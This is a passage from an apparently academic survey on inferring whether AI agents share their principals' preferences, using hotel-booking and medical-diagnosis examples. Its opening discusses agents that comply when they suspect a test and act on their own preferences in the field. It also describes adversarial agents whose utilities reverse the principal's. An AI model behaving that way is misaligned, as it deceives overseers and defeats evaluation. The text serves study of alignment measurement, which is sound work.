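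Testing the axioms can't reveal this behaviour if the agent's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't depend on the menu. Compliance averaged over the two states is then fixed in each setting, which is all that LAM requires. If some menus look more like tests than others, compliance varies from menu to menu and proportionality can fail. The designs that identify preferences best may also be the easiest for the agent to recognise as tests, because they repeat the same request for three hotels thousands of times, which few real travellers would do.

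A real difference in compliance between the two settings doesn't prove deception either. The field agent may know less about its users, have a different system prompt or face menus on which it makes more mistakes. Random mistakes lower measured compliance just as disobedience does, so an agent that books correctly from three hotels in the laboratory but picks carelessly from forty in the field would show the same drop as one that had been hiding its preferences. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to give the agent the same menus and information in both settings and change only the signs that it is being tested.

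## When the menu is misread or not recorded

All the methods described so far compare choices across menus, so they assume that the agent read each menu correctly and that the analyst knows what was on it. But a language model can misunderstand the options it is given, and a company's log may record what the agent booked but not the other options.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an agent that may misread the menu. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. She means papers in economics journals, but the agent interprets economics more broadly and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. This can happen even if the agent has exactly her taste in papers.

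### An agent that chooses from its own reading

In this model, the agent deterministically recommends one option for each menu. It has a strict ranking of all the options, written $\succ$, and an *interpretation operator* $I$, which maps each menu $S$ to the set $I(S)$ of options the agent considers. The agent recommends whatever it ranks highest in $I(S)$. That set can omit hotels on the menu and include hotels that aren't. The analyst sees neither the ranking nor the operator.

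Kops and Tsakas put one restriction on the misreading, called monotonicity:

$$S\subseteq T\;\Rightarrow\; I(S)\subseteq I(T)$$

Adding hotels to a menu can add hotels to the agent's reading of it but can never remove any. In the journal example, the agent may be wrong about what counts as economics and what counts as social science, but if it counts something as economics, it must also count it as social science.

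This is enough to make some choices informative. Suppose the agent books the garden hotel $y$ from $\{y,z\}$ and the harbour hotel $x$ from $\{x,y,z\}$. The agent must have considered the garden hotel on the smaller menu to choose it. By monotonicity, it also considered the garden hotel on the larger menu, where it chose the harbour hotel instead. So it prefers the harbour hotel to the garden hotel. In general, the agent prefers one option to another if it picks the first from some menu and the second from a smaller menu contained in it.

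In ordinary revealed preference theory, booking the harbour hotel from any menu that contains the garden hotel is enough to show that the agent prefers the harbour hotel. When the agent may have overlooked the garden hotel, the analyst also needs the second, smaller menu to rule that out.

The comparisons found in this way must not contradict each other. If the same agent books the harbour hotel when it is the only one available but the garden hotel from $\{x,y\}$, then by the same reasoning it prefers garden to harbour, and no ranking can satisfy both comparisons. *No Shifted Cycles*, the paper's central condition, rules out such contradictions, including longer ones that involve several options. Kops and Tsakas prove that a record fits their model exactly when it satisfies this condition. They also prove that one can infer nothing about the ranking from the record beyond these comparisons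 and those that follow by transitivity.

### A hotel that cannot be ranked

In one of the paper's examples, the principal ranks three options $x\succ y\succ z$. The agent's recommendations satisfy No Shifted Cycles, but we can infer from them only that the agent ranks $x$ above $y$. It could rank $z$ first, second or last. The middle column below shows a record with these properties (own construction), next to the choices of an agent that reads every menu correctly and shares the principal's ranking.

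| Menu | Agent that may misread | Correct reading, principal's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| $\{x\}$ | harbour | harbour |
| $\{y\}$ | garden | garden |
| $\{z\}$ | garden | station |
| $\{x,y\}$ | harbour | harbour |
| $\{x,z\}$ | harbour | harbour |
| $\{y,z\}$ | garden | garden |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | harbour | harbour |

Whenever adding options to a menu changes the first agent's choice, the agent switches from the garden hotel to the harbour hotel. It never picks the station hotel, even when no other hotel is available. The agent may be overlooking the station hotel on every menu, in which case its choices can't show where it ranks that hotel.

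This agent books what the principal would have booked on every menu that offers a real choice, yet its favourite may be the station hotel, her least favourite. Kops and Tsakas make the general point that all of an agent's recommendations may suit the principal even though its preferences differ from hers. In the Luce Alignment Model, full compliance could hide an agent's preferences in this way, whereas here a gap in what the agent notices hides them.

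The agent's hidden preference starts to matter if someone corrects how it reads the menu. Kops and Tsakas suggest that when a record passes their test, its mistakes can be traced to misreading alone, so more training in reading the menu could solve the problem. That seems too optimistic for this agent, because better reading helps the principal only if the agent's preferences already match the principal's. If the agent ranks the station hotel first, it will book that hotel whenever it can once it reads menus correctly (own inference).

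The two agents in the table differ only on the menu with just the station hotel. The theorems assume that the analyst observes a choice from every menu, including those with a single option, but single-option menus are unlikely to appear in a log of ordinary work. Without the three single-option rows, even the record of the agent that reads correctly would show only that it prefers harbour to garden.

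An analyst with access to the agent can fill this gap with little effort by asking it to book from lists of one hotel each. If the agent books every hotel offered this way, monotonicity implies that it considers every available hotel on every menu. If the analyst also has the agent's picks from longer menus, the ordinary rule applies again, and choosing harbour when garden was available means the agent prefers harbour.

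### When longer menus hide options

Monotonicity is plausible for an agent that has misunderstood a category, but much less so for one that runs out of attention. If an agent considers only the first few results in a list, adding hotels can push the garden hotel beyond the results it considers. Suppose the agent likes the garden hotel best and books it from a short list, but misses it on a long one and books the harbour hotel. An analyst who applies the rule for nested menus would then infer the reverse of the agent's true preference.

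Models of limited attention instead assume that removing an option the agent doesn't consider won't change which other options it considers, as *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) describes. So if removing a hotel that the agent didn't book changes the booking, the agent must have considered that hotel and preferred the one it booked.

The two assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same choices. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* gives a three-option record in which the choices from pairs go round in a circle. No single ranking explains it, but limited attention does, and so does shortlisting, in which the chooser narrows the menu by one criterion before choosing by another. Here is a circle of this kind (own example):

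| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| $\{x,y\}$ | harbour |
| $\{y,z\}$ | garden |
| $\{x,z\}$ | station |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | harbour |

Under limited attention, removing the garden hotel from the full menu changes the choice from harbour to station. The agent therefore considered the garden hotel and prefers harbour to it, but the station hotel could be anywhere in its ranking. Under monotonicity, the agent considered all three hotels on the full menu, because it picked the garden and station hotels from smaller menus, so it prefers harbour to both. If the analyst also learns that the agent books the harbour hotel when nothing else is available, the record violates No Shifted Cycles, although limited attention still explains it.

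The analyst must assume something about how the agent errs before drawing conclusions about what it wants. Kops and Tsakas also consider an agent that always recommends something from the menu but need not satisfy monotonicity. They prove that its choices reveal nothing about its ranking, because it may have considered only the option it picked from each menu.

### Double monotonicity

To recover the whole ranking, Kops and Tsakas strengthen monotonicity so that it holds in both directions:

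$$I(S)\subseteq I(T)\;\Leftrightarrow\; S\subseteq T$$

Under this condition, which they call *double monotonicity*, the agent is also right whenever it takes one menu to be part of another. For example, if it treats all of economics as social science, economics is part of social science. The agent in the earlier table fails this requirement because it gives the same answer for the garden hotel alone as for the station hotel alone.

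The condition allows only one kind of misreading, a consistent mix-up of names in which the agent always takes each hotel for some particular other one (or for itself). If we start with one hotel and add the other two one at a time, each addition makes the menu strictly larger, so the agent's reading must also get strictly larger. With three hotels in total, the reading must contain exactly one hotel, then two, then three. The agent therefore reads each one-hotel menu as a single hotel, and it must read different one-hotel menus as different hotels. Kops and Tsakas prove the same result for any number of options.

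A consistent mix-up is easy to undo. The agent's choices from one-hotel menus show which hotel it takes for which, and after that correction its choices from larger menus give the full ranking. The analyst can also check whether a record fits this version of the model. It does so exactly when three conditions hold:

- The agent's choices from pairs don't go round in a circle.
- If it makes the same choice from a menu and from a larger one that contains it, it makes that choice from every menu in between.
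- It gives different answers for different one-hotel menus.

Once the analyst has the agent's full ranking, they can compare it directly with the principal's. But an agent with exactly the same ranking may still book badly. In another of the paper's examples, the agent shares the principal's ranking, $x\succ y\succ z$, but mistakes the harbour hotel for the garden hotel, the garden hotel for the station hotel, and the station hotel for the harbour hotel.

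| Menu | Agent's reading | Recommendation | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x\}$ | $\{y\}$ | garden | no |
| $\{y\}$ | $\{z\}$ | station | no |
| $\{z\}$ | $\{x\}$ | harbour | no |
| $\{x,y\}$ | $\{y,z\}$ | garden | yes |
| $\{y,z\}$ | $\{x,z\}$ | harbour | no |
| $\{x,z\}$ | $\{x,y\}$ | harbour | yes |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | $\{x,y,z\}$ | harbour | yes |

Four of the seven recommendations aren't on the menu. A fifth, the garden hotel from $\{x,y\}$, is on the menu but isn't the one she would have chosen. A match rate would make this agent look badly misaligned, although its preferences are identical to hers.

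The impossible recommendations are also the ones that reveal the mix-up, but a log could easily omit them because a booking system would reject a request for a hotel with no rooms. If the log includes only completed bookings, the analyst sees the agent choose garden over harbour from the pair and harbour over garden from the full menu, which looks like plain inconsistency (own inference). The log should therefore include failed requests.

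To guarantee that the agent recommends something on the menu, Kops and Tsakas add a condition called *idempotence*, which means that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing, so $I(I(S))=I(S)$. If any mix-up of names must be consistent, the agent can meet this condition only by mixing up no names, so it reads every menu correctly. A record fits this version exactly when it satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, the classic test of rational choice. The axiom says that if an agent ever chooses $x$ when $y$ is available, it never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.

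The model's main practical weakness is that it doesn't allow for chance. An agent that samples its answers could violate No Shifted Cycles through one unlucky draw, and Kops and Tsakas leave choice probabilities to future work. But misreading is a problem for the probabilistic models too. Suppose an agent has the principal's preferences but overlooks the harbour hotel one time in five whenever other hotels are on offer. Its choices are a mixture of her Luce rule, with weight 0.8, and a rule that never picks the harbour hotel, with weight 0.2. The Luce Alignment Model can fit these choices arbitrarily closely with a compliance of 0.8 and an agent that strongly dislikes the harbour hotel (own derivation), so the analyst would mistake an oversight for a strong dislike.

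### Logs that leave out the menu

Suppose now that the agent reads every menu correctly, but the log doesn't show which options it contained. The agent has the principal's preferences and books either the harbour or the station hotel. When both have rooms, it books the harbour hotel 75% of the time. The harbour hotel is full on half the nights, and then the agent books the station hotel. Over a year, 37.5% of its bookings are at the harbour hotel and 62.5% at the station hotel. An analyst who assumed that both hotels always had rooms would conclude that the agent prefers the station hotel by 5 to 3, when it actually prefers the harbour hotel by 3 to 1.

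If the analyst knows only that the station hotel always had rooms, they can only partially identify the probability that the agent chooses the harbour hotel when it has rooms. That probability is at least 37.5%. Even rough information about availability narrows the range. If the analyst learns that the harbour hotel was full on at least 40% of nights, the lower limit rises to 62.5%, which is enough to show that the agent prefers the harbour hotel (own calculation).

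Gupta studies a related loss of information from the point of view of the company that keeps the log. Two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the same hotel is best for both. Both agents book it, so the log has two identical entries. The company wants to know whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links, but it can't tell from the bookings which group of customers is larger.

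The model divides users into a fixed list of types. Let $p_k$ be the share of users who are of type $k$, and let $q_a$ be the share of log entries in category $a$, such as "business hotel". The matrix entry $A_{ak}$ is the probability that an agent working for a type-$k$ user produces an entry in category $a$. Then

$$q=Ap$$

The company estimates $A$ by running the agent for users whose type it knows, observes $q$ in the log, and wants to learn about $p$. If $d_k$ is how much more a type-$k$ user would gain from soundproofing than from transport links, the company needs only the average difference, $d^{\mathsf T}p$.

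The log determines this average, whatever frequencies turn up in it, exactly when $d$ lies in the *row space* of $A$. This means that there are weights $v$, one for each log category, with $d=A^{\mathsf T}v$. The average gain is then just a weighted sum of the log frequencies:

$$d^{\mathsf T}p=v^{\mathsf T}Ap=v^{\mathsf T}q$$

If no such weights exist, some shift in the mix of users changes the average gain without changing any log frequency. Gupta presents this as a standard result applied to a new question.

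In the paper's smallest example, there are two types of user, and agents for both produce the first kind of log entry 80% of the time and the second kind 20% of the time. The log therefore has the same 80/20 split whatever the mix of users. The gains from investing in soundproofing rather than transport links are $d=(-0.3,\,0.5)$ for the two types, so the company can conclude only that the average gain lies in the interval $[-0.3,\,0.5]$. More entries would not narrow this interval. The company can still limit its losses by investing in soundproofing, since it then loses at most 0.3 compared with the better choice, whereas it could lose 0.5 by investing in transport links.

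The log identifies the average gain as soon as the two types' agents behave differently. Suppose agents for the second type produce the first kind of entry only 60% of the time. The weights are then −1.1 and 2.9, and a log that shows 70% and 30% implies an average gain of $-1.1\times0.7+2.9\times0.3=0.10$ (own illustration). An error of one percentage point in those shares would change the result by 0.04, so the log would have to be fairly long.

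Gupta also proves that merging log categories can never narrow the range of answers that fit the exact frequencies, and may widen it. For example, a log that records only "business hotel" can't be more informative than one that records which business hotel was chosen.

### An experiment with two models

Gupta tested the method by sending 2,400 requests each to GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, using the choice tasks described in the previous section. For each model, Gupta used 960 tasks to estimate $A$ and the other 1,440 as an artificial field log, in which Mini chose the best option 73% of the time and Nano 56%.

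The question was whether users would gain more from an investment in capacity or in flexibility. There were four types of user, mixed in three different proportions. One kind of log recorded only the type of product the agent chose, and the other also recorded which of three contexts the task came from. Neither recorded the full menu. The combinations of three task framings, three user mixes, two kinds of log and two models gave 36 intervals for the average gain. All 36 included zero, so none showed which investment was better.

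The models' mistakes don't explain this, because all 18 intervals also included zero when an algorithm that always picks the best option replaced the models. So a more capable agent would not have settled the question with this much data. It isn't clear whether more data would have. The intervals were deliberately cautious, and Gupta says the experiment doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from what the log records and how much from its length.

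In the follow-up, where the models only had to name the largest weight in the prompt, the log recorded that answer instead of the product they chose. These answers resolved three of nine comparisons for each model, while the original choices on the same tasks resolved none. The intervals were half as wide on average. A program that copied the weights from the prompt resolved seven of nine.

The models' answers were all correct, but the program still did better because the analysis had to allow for the chance that a model would report the wrong attribute, and there were only 40 test cases per type and framing to estimate that chance from. A program that copies the input has no such error rate to estimate. If a user has given her preferences in a structured form, it makes sense to keep that field in the log.

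The follow-up is weaker evidence than it may appear from these counts. By design, the largest weight completely identified the user's type, so the new log contained information that had to be inferred from the old one. Gupta also chose the follow-up after seeing that the first experiment had resolved nothing. All the preferences were synthetic, no human took part, and the tasks came from a single generator. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its sole, independent author used OpenAI's Codex for proof drafts, code and text.

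### From product decisions to alignment

Gupta's target also differs from alignment. Even if both agents in the hotel story serve their users perfectly, the company still can't tell which investment to make. Gupta mentions Suleymanov's work as an example of identification from choices across menus, and states that the unresolved intervals do not refute identification from richer observations.

The equation does carry over to the Luce Alignment Model, which has the form $q=Ap$ on any one menu. The columns of $A$ are the principal's Luce rule and the agent's own, and $p$ is $(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$. The alignment problem is harder because the analyst can't estimate the second column by running the agent without a principal, and in field data doesn't know the first column either. The analyst has to use variation in the menu to make up for this missing information.

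A log that records choices coarsely and omits the menus can lose all information about whether the agent's preferences match the principal's. Suppose the harbour and station hotels belong to one chain, the garden hotel is independent, and the log records only whether the agent booked the chain. The principal has her usual utilities, $(1,2/3,1/3)$, and the agent has $(1,2,3)$, which reverses her ranking. The table shows how often each of them would book the chain under their own rule (own calculation).

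| Menu | Principal's rule | Agent's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| $\{x,y\}$ | 60% | 33.3% |
| $\{y,z\}$ | 33.3% | 60% |
| $\{x,z\}$ | 100% | 100% |
| $\{x,y,z\}$ | 66.7% | 66.7% |

If the first two menus are equally common and the log doesn't record which menu was offered each time, the chain's share of bookings is the same under both rules, and therefore at every level of compliance. The two columns of $A$ are identical, as in the example with the interval $[-0.3,\,0.5]$. However long the log is, the analyst can't distinguish an agent that always defers to the principal from one that always acts on the opposite preferences.

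Recording the menu separates them again. An analyst who knew both rules and saw that the chain was booked 46.7% of the time from $\{x,y\}$ could work out that compliance is one half. An analyst who didn't know the rules still couldn't, because these four menus give only three informative numbers for the model's five unknowns. Recording the name of the hotel as well gives five informative numbers.

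## Separating preferences from beliefs and errors

The hotels so far have had fixed qualities, so a choice between them depended only on what the chooser wanted. Most real choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose the harbour hotel might not be quiet on the night. An agent that is certain it will be quiet can book it as often as an agent that cares twice as much about quiet but thinks there is only a 50% chance of it. The utility the analyst recovers from either log combines a belief with a preference, and the analyst can't separate them using the log alone.

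### One diagnosis, two explanations

Medical diagnosis shows the problem clearly. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness (a false negative). Diagnosing illness costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and ruling it out costs $p\,c_{FN}$. Someone who minimises expected cost therefore diagnoses illness when

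$$p>\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Two AI agents can both diagnose illness in the same patient for different reasons. One believes the probability of illness is 20% and counts a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm, so it diagnoses illness whenever the probability is above one in six (about 17%). The other believes the probability is just over 50% and weighs the two errors equally, so its threshold is one half. A clinician who also counts a missed illness as five times as bad shares the first agent's priorities but not the second's, yet she can't tell from this diagnosis which agent she has.

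Observing an agent's diagnoses of more patients may not separate its preferences from its beliefs. An agent with accurate beliefs that considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm diagnoses illness whenever the odds of illness exceed 1 to 4. An agent that weighs the two errors equally but always puts the odds at four times their true value makes the same diagnoses.

If the agents can also defer, for instance by ordering more tests at a cost $c_D$, they can have a second threshold. When $c_D$ is low enough, an agent defers if $p$ is between $c_D/c_{FN}$ and $1-c_D/c_{FP}$. But the two agents below still make the same decision for every patient (own calculation).

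| | Accurate agent | Alarmist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the odds of illness | the true odds | four times the true odds |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed illness | 4 | 0.55 |
| Cost of deferring | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both decision-makers rule out illness when its true probability is below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose illness above 50%. Yet one thinks a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it is about half as bad.

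### Asking for the belief separately

An analyst who knew an agent's beliefs could infer its costs from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, try this with language models by asking them for their beliefs. They tested GPT-5 (at its high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, all released in 2025.

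The models received short descriptions of patients in four domains. The heart-disease cases came from electrocardiogram records at Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes cases came from a US health survey. For fever in children and colic in crying infants, the researchers used probability networks that clinicians had specified. In one request, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate request, they asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, so a model could defer.

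To estimate the costs, the researchers assume that a model chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a\mid p)=\frac{e^{-L(a,p)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-L(b,p)}}$$

where $L(a,p)$ is the action's expected cost at the reported probability. This is the Luce rule with utility $e^{-L}$. With the accurate agent's costs and a reported probability of 20%, either diagnosis has an expected cost of 0.8 and deferring costs 0.5, so the formula gives 30% for each diagnosis and 40% for deferring. The estimate consists of the three costs that make the model's actual decisions most likely. Because choices don't separate strength of preference from noise, only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

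Yamin and colleagues then count how often a model made the decision that minimises expected cost, given the relevant probability and a set of costs. The table shows these consistency scores, averaged over the four domains.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, model told its own reported probability | Fitted, model told the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
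| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

So a single set of costs describes most of a model's decisions in a domain, though far from all of them. Some of this consistency is easy to achieve, because a model that defers on every patient scores 100% if the fitted cost of deferring is low enough. The researchers report that some models almost always deferred under the plain prompt. GPT-5 at minimal effort may be an example in the diabetes domain, where the fitted costs matched 98.6% of its decisions and its stated costs matched none.

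### Stated costs and revealed costs

All four models stated a higher penalty for a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the penalty for deferring. Giving the model a particular patient's details before asking for its penalties didn't reliably help. It raised the match with Llama's decisions from 55% to 60%, but lowered the match with DeepSeek's from 41% to 32%.

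Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly, but the wording of their request allows a milder reading. They told the model that it was helping to design a clinical decision support system and asked what it thought the relative costs *should* be. A doctor might well say that a missed illness should count for ten times as much as a false alarm and then fail to act that way, without misreporting anything. The comparison also favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Still, a model's stated priorities would have been a poor guide to its behaviour for a principal who asked about them.

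### Steering by prompt

A clinician who can't rely on a model's own account of its costs might instead tell it which costs to use. The researchers tried this with several sets of costs and re-estimated the model's costs from its new decisions. They measured progress toward the requested costs on a logarithmic scale, so if the ratio of missed-illness to false-alarm costs started at 2 and the prompt specified 8, a new ratio of 4 would count as halfway.

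The ratios usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to come within 20% of the required movement, and GPT-5 at minimal effort was the most likely to fall short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot. DeepSeek's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and even GPT-5's did so in 12.5% of settings at high effort and 25% at minimal effort.

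An agent that moves halfway toward an instruction may be using an intermediate set of costs for every patient, or it may be following the instruction for some patients and using its old costs for others. Only the second kind of agent fits the Luce Alignment Model. The two kinds can't be distinguished from a single set of fitted costs (own inference).

The researchers also tested whether the split into beliefs and costs predicts a prompt's effect. For each prompt, they simulated a perfectly rational decision-maker, changed only what the prompt was meant to change, and compared the predicted fall in losses with the actual one.

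| What the prompt gave the model | What the simulation changed | Correlation with the actual fall in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to use | costs, to those in the prompt | 0.56 |
| Costs to use | costs, to those fitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| The true probability | beliefs only | −0.26 |
| The true probability | beliefs, and costs fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

Only the 0.56 is a real forecast, because it uses nothing from after the prompt. For the 0.91 and 0.75, the researchers estimated the costs from the same decisions whose losses they were predicting. These two figures still support the interpretation that models adopted the stated costs imperfectly and then acted fairly consistently on whatever costs they had adopted.

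The −0.26 result is the most troubling one for treating beliefs and preferences separately. Correcting a model's beliefs should have helped most where those beliefs did the most harm, but it didn't. Once a prompt mentioned a probability, the models became more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. So a prompt meant to supply a fact also changed the models' apparent preferences.

### Is the reported probability the belief behind the decision?

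All these preference estimates assume that a model acts on the number it reports. Suppose the accurate agent acts on the true odds but reports odds four times as high. The analyst would attribute the alarmist agent's preferences to it and conclude that a missed illness matters about half as much to it as a false alarm, when it really matters four times as much. The analyst could not detect this error from the consistency score, which would be perfect.

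Yamin and colleagues tested how much errors in the reports affect their estimates. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios under the plain prompt by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per patient changed them by less than 2%. These results are reassuring about random error, but neither check can detect consistent exaggeration in one direction.

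Other tests check whether the report leaves out information. If the reported probability summarises all the model's information about a patient, then among patients with the same reported probability, those the model diagnoses as ill should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), an earlier study of the same medical domains, found that models fail this test because their actions reveal information about the diagnosis that their reports omit.

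An analyst can mistake such hidden information for a preference. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for every patient in a group, but acts as if half of them had a 55% chance and the other half a 5% chance. It treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, so it diagnoses illness in the first half and rules it out in the second. The analyst sees that the model diagnoses illness in half the patients with a reported 30% chance, and infers that 30% is its threshold for diagnosing illness. The analyst then concludes that the model treats a missed illness as 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (own calculation).

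When the analyst mentioned the costs of errors while asking for the probability, the reports left out more of what the actions revealed for three of the four models, most of all for DeepSeek. Preferences can therefore affect the reported probability as well as the decision, which is a good reason to ask for the probability without mentioning costs, as the main experiment did.

The main experiment contains further evidence against the premise that the model acts on the probability it reports. One condition added the model's own reported probability to the decision prompt. This changed the fitted costs substantially (own inference), but it should have changed nothing if the model had already been acting on that number. GPT-5 at high effort always followed a cost-minimising rule in this condition, so the estimated costs probably describe its behaviour there well. But they describe a model that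 has just been given a probability, which few users would provide.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports more favourable evidence. It asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks and offered them contracts they could accept or decline. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. This standard of rationality was lenient, though, because it required only that the models act as if they preferred more money to less.

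Some philosophers would question whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are facts separate from its behavior. On the *interpretationist* view, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes as its starting point, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them makes its actions predictable enough. This makes the question testable, but the decisions alone can't distinguish the accurate agent from the alarmist one, because both descriptions predict every decision equally well. To tell them apart, we have to interpret more of the agent's behavior, such as its answers to direct questions or its choices in other tasks.

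### When the errors are unknown

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs and costs, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about people, but their argument applies equally to AI agents.

They describe a chooser by a reward function $R$, which represents its preferences, and a *planner* $\pi$, which turns those preferences into behaviour and contains all the chooser's skills, biases and mistakes. The paper writes the planner as $p$, but here $p$ stands for a probability. The observer sees only the behaviour $\pi(R)$. They assume that the observer already knows what the chooser would do in every situation, which is the most that behavioural data could reveal.

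Even then, any reward function $R$ fits the observed behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces that behaviour anyway. An agent that always books the harbour hotel may like it best, or may like the station hotel best and have a fixed habit of booking the harbour hotel. Observing a rational agent in new environments can reduce the more familiar ambiguity, in which many rewards make the same behaviour optimal, but new environments need not reduce this ambiguity between reward and planner.

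The natural reply is that some explanations are simpler than others. A fixed habit that overrides every desire sounds contrived, and scientists routinely reject contrived explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and their argument goes as follows:

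1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. The chooser may want nothing and act from habit, or want exactly whatever it does at each moment, or hate whatever it does and always pick the worst option.
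3. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So for any sensible account of what someone wants, an account with the opposite wants is about equally simple.
4. The sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased the chooser is in every situation.

The first three steps need a programming language in which operations like "apply" and "reverse" are short, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in this sense. The fourth step is a conjecture, which the paper supports by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to state how much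 stronger.

The third step accounts for most of the identification problem by itself. Under the Luce Alignment Model, an agent with utility $v=1/u$ is adversarial. But an agent that shares the principal's utility $u$ makes exactly the same choices if a sign error in its planner leads it to pick options in proportion to $1/u$ (own derivation). Both agents harm the principal equally, but correcting the first requires changing its values, while the second only needs its planner fixed.

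### Replies to the argument

The most common solution is to assume a form for the errors. The Luce rule assumes that better options are chosen more often, which excludes planners that systematically choose worse ones. Researchers who study people have also assumed specific biases, such as an exaggerated preference for immediate rewards, and estimated them jointly with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such methods can work well on well-specified problems, but argue that the assumption must come from outside the data and that a wrong one misleads. For example, if the analyst assumes that errors are random, a mistake that someone makes repeatedly looks like a preference.

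An analyst can give an AI agent tasks in which the prompt states the preferences exactly, as Gupta did with GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, and measure its mistakes. This is harder to do with people. The analyst can then use those mistakes to build an error model for tasks where the preferences are unknown (own suggestion). This assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, and that its errors with stated preferences don't already reflect preferences of its own.

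Another reply is that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann say this shows that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, will determine the rest. But the agreement has limits, since Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It is also unclear whether intuitions about human motives work for a language model. An observer who sees a person repeat a harmful choice has some idea whether it reflects a habit, a lapse or what the person wants, but has much less to go on when a model does the same.

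Richer data can help if they include the process that produced the choice. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want to win his money and infer from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. These explanations give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs, but both predict that she calls. If Alice were a program, her code could show which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

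Developers of AI systems can actually inspect the network. But an analyst can read the code to tell an agent's preferences from its beliefs only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. The variables in a neural network have no labels, so the analyst must first work out what they represent.

The conjecture in the fourth step may also be false. The shortest program that reproduces an agent's behaviour might work by applying a real planner to a real reward. The absurd pairs would then only add a few lines to that program, so the sensible pair would be about as simple as they are, and perhaps simpler. This seems more plausible for an AI system with an explicit objective in its code than for a person or a language model. Even then, the reversed pair would be almost as simple as the sensible one, so the analyst would still need a reason to believe that the agent tends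 to act on its preferences rather than against them.

### What a principal needs to know before delegating

A principal needs to know whether letting the agent decide will turn out better than deciding herself, and this doesn't always require completely separating the agent's beliefs from its preferences. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a decision under uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and values together.

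In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it pays 2 on average, so she would always open it. Bob knows more, because he can look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts. But he may value opening the box 4 more than she does, or 3 less. The table gives Alice's average payoff in each case (own calculation, with the case of shared values added).

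| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shares her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, if he values opening at 4 more | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he values opening at 3 less | 1.83 |

If the two biases are equally likely, as in the original example, delegating yields 1.92 on average and Alice should keep the decision. She has to weigh Bob's better information against the chance that he is biased. If there were at least a 20% chance that Bob shared her values, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two biases, she should delegate.

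Alice might not be able to tell from Bob's record alone which case she is in. If he values opening the box at 4 more than she does, he opens it whatever he has seen. An agent with Alice's values and no extra information would also always open it, so the two records would be identical (own inference). Correcting Bob's values would raise her payoff if he is well informed but misaligned, whereas an aligned but ignorant Bob needs information.

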